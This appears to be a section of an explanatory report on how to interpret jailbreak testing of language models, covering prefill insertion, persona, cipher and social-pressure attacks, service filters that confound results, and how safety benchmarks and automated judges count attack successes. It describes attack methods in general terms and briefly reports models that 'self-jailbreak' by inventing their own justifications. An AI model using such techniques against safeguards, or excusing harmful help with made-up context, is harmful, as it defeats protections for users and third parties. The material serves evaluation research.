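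An experiment could separate concern about harm from suspicion by inserting openings that range from harmless to very harmful, and telling the model about the insertion in half of the trials. If recovery depended on how harmful the opening was in both halves, suspicion could not explain it. If the model recovered only when told, its safety would depend on noticing the attack. Wang and colleagues found that warnings increased detection and resistance but also made models flag more of their own text.

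### The deceived professional

Semantic attacks call for a different defence of the model, that its priorities were sound but its information was false. A pharmacist who accepts a convincing forged prescription has made a factual mistake, and few people would conclude that the pharmacist doesn't care about patients.

This defence works only if the attack creates a false belief that, if true, would justify the answer. A fictional framing often doesn't. A model may believe that a user is writing a novel, but working instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous in a novel.

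Many attacks create no relevant belief. Examples are the praise and time limits that raised compliance in the study by Meincke and colleagues. A translated request contains the same facts as the original. A model that correctly answers a request in cipher must have decoded the words, though it may still have failed to register the harm. Llama-3.1-8B's harm signal stayed high under persona framing, which is hard to reconcile with the model having been deceived about the harm.

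A false belief is only a partial excuse. A pharmacist who handed out opioids to anyone with a note reading "I am a doctor" would be careless, and carelessness about other people's safety is partly a failure of values. A careful model would require a better reason when the possible harm is greater, so a thin justification should work only when the risk is minor. A false belief excuses the self-jailbreaking models that Yong and Bach studied even less, because those models made up the justifications themselves.

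An attack that succeeds through a plausible false context is weak evidence that a value was missing, while one that succeeds through rewording alone is much stronger evidence. Success through social pressure falls somewhere in between, because the model may have a real disposition against harm that other tendencies outweigh.

### A robust model or a robust service?

A failed attack does not by itself show that a model's values are sound. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support prefilled answers. This restriction protects the service but doesn't change how the model would continue a prefill. It also limits outside research, because Wang and colleagues could run their preference test only on models that accepted prefills.

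Software between the tester and the model can also change what is being tested. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix in its software for building AI agents. If a conversation ends with a partly written answer, called a prefill, and the model does not accept prefills, the software now adds a user message after it. The prefill then becomes an earlier turn of the conversation. A researcher who overlooked this change would be running a different test, and Opus 4.5 responded quite differently to these two kinds of insertion.

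Filters raise the same problem for semantic attacks. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology that can decline a request. A declined response names the policy area in a label, so a tester who checks it can tell these refusals from the model's own. Developers can also have the service retry a declined request on another model, so a tester may record an answer from a model they did not mean to test. The service also checks whether earlier messages have changed since the model produced its reasoning. If they have, it returns an error by default for newer accounts, which makes it harder to rewrite a conversation's history.

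Testers with special access can distinguish the effect of a model's training from the effect of the service's filters. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists three kinds of access that OpenAI gave outside evaluators: the ordinary service, the service without its filters, and a version without harmlessness training. Suppose the ordinary service gave harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests, the unfiltered service to 20 per cent, and the version without harmlessness training to 80 per cent. Training would account for a drop of 60 percentage points and the filters for another 19. A tester with access only to the ordinary service could not tell whether the model would have answered 20 per cent of the requests without the filters, or only 2 per cent.

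### What a success rate counts

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is a current example of how testers compare systems. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), it combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type, but refusals count for more.

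Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to estimate what a determined user could get from each. It is less useful for comparing what the models learned, because a filter may raise a closed model's score. The index also leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes refusals easier to score, but it excludes cases where a model with general values might differ most from one with a list of forbidden topics.

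*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a system reliably. In July 2026, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each defeated for under $300. Cost reflects an attacker's persistence better than a success rate does, but both describe the whole service.

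Rates reported under the same benchmark name can measure different things. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original version applies 16 attack methods to each harmful request and uses one automated judge. A widely used leaderboard sends the requests unaltered and uses a different judge. The original version therefore measures resistance to attack, while the leaderboard mostly measures ordinary refusal.

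A model can also answer a dangerous request without giving harmful help, because it may not know enough to be useful. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, also from FAR.AI, therefore pairs a test of chemistry knowledge with dangerous requests on the same material. GPT-4o and o1, two older OpenAI models, each scored between 70 and 75 per cent on the knowledge test. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain o1's lower compliance.

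Automated judges also make errors. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists these among its main sources of uncertainty, along with the choice of prompts and the variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. Judge errors matter most for the safest systems. Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 2 per cent of requests, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the safe answers as harmful. The measured rate is 6.7 per cent, and nearly three quarters of the recorded successes are false alarms.
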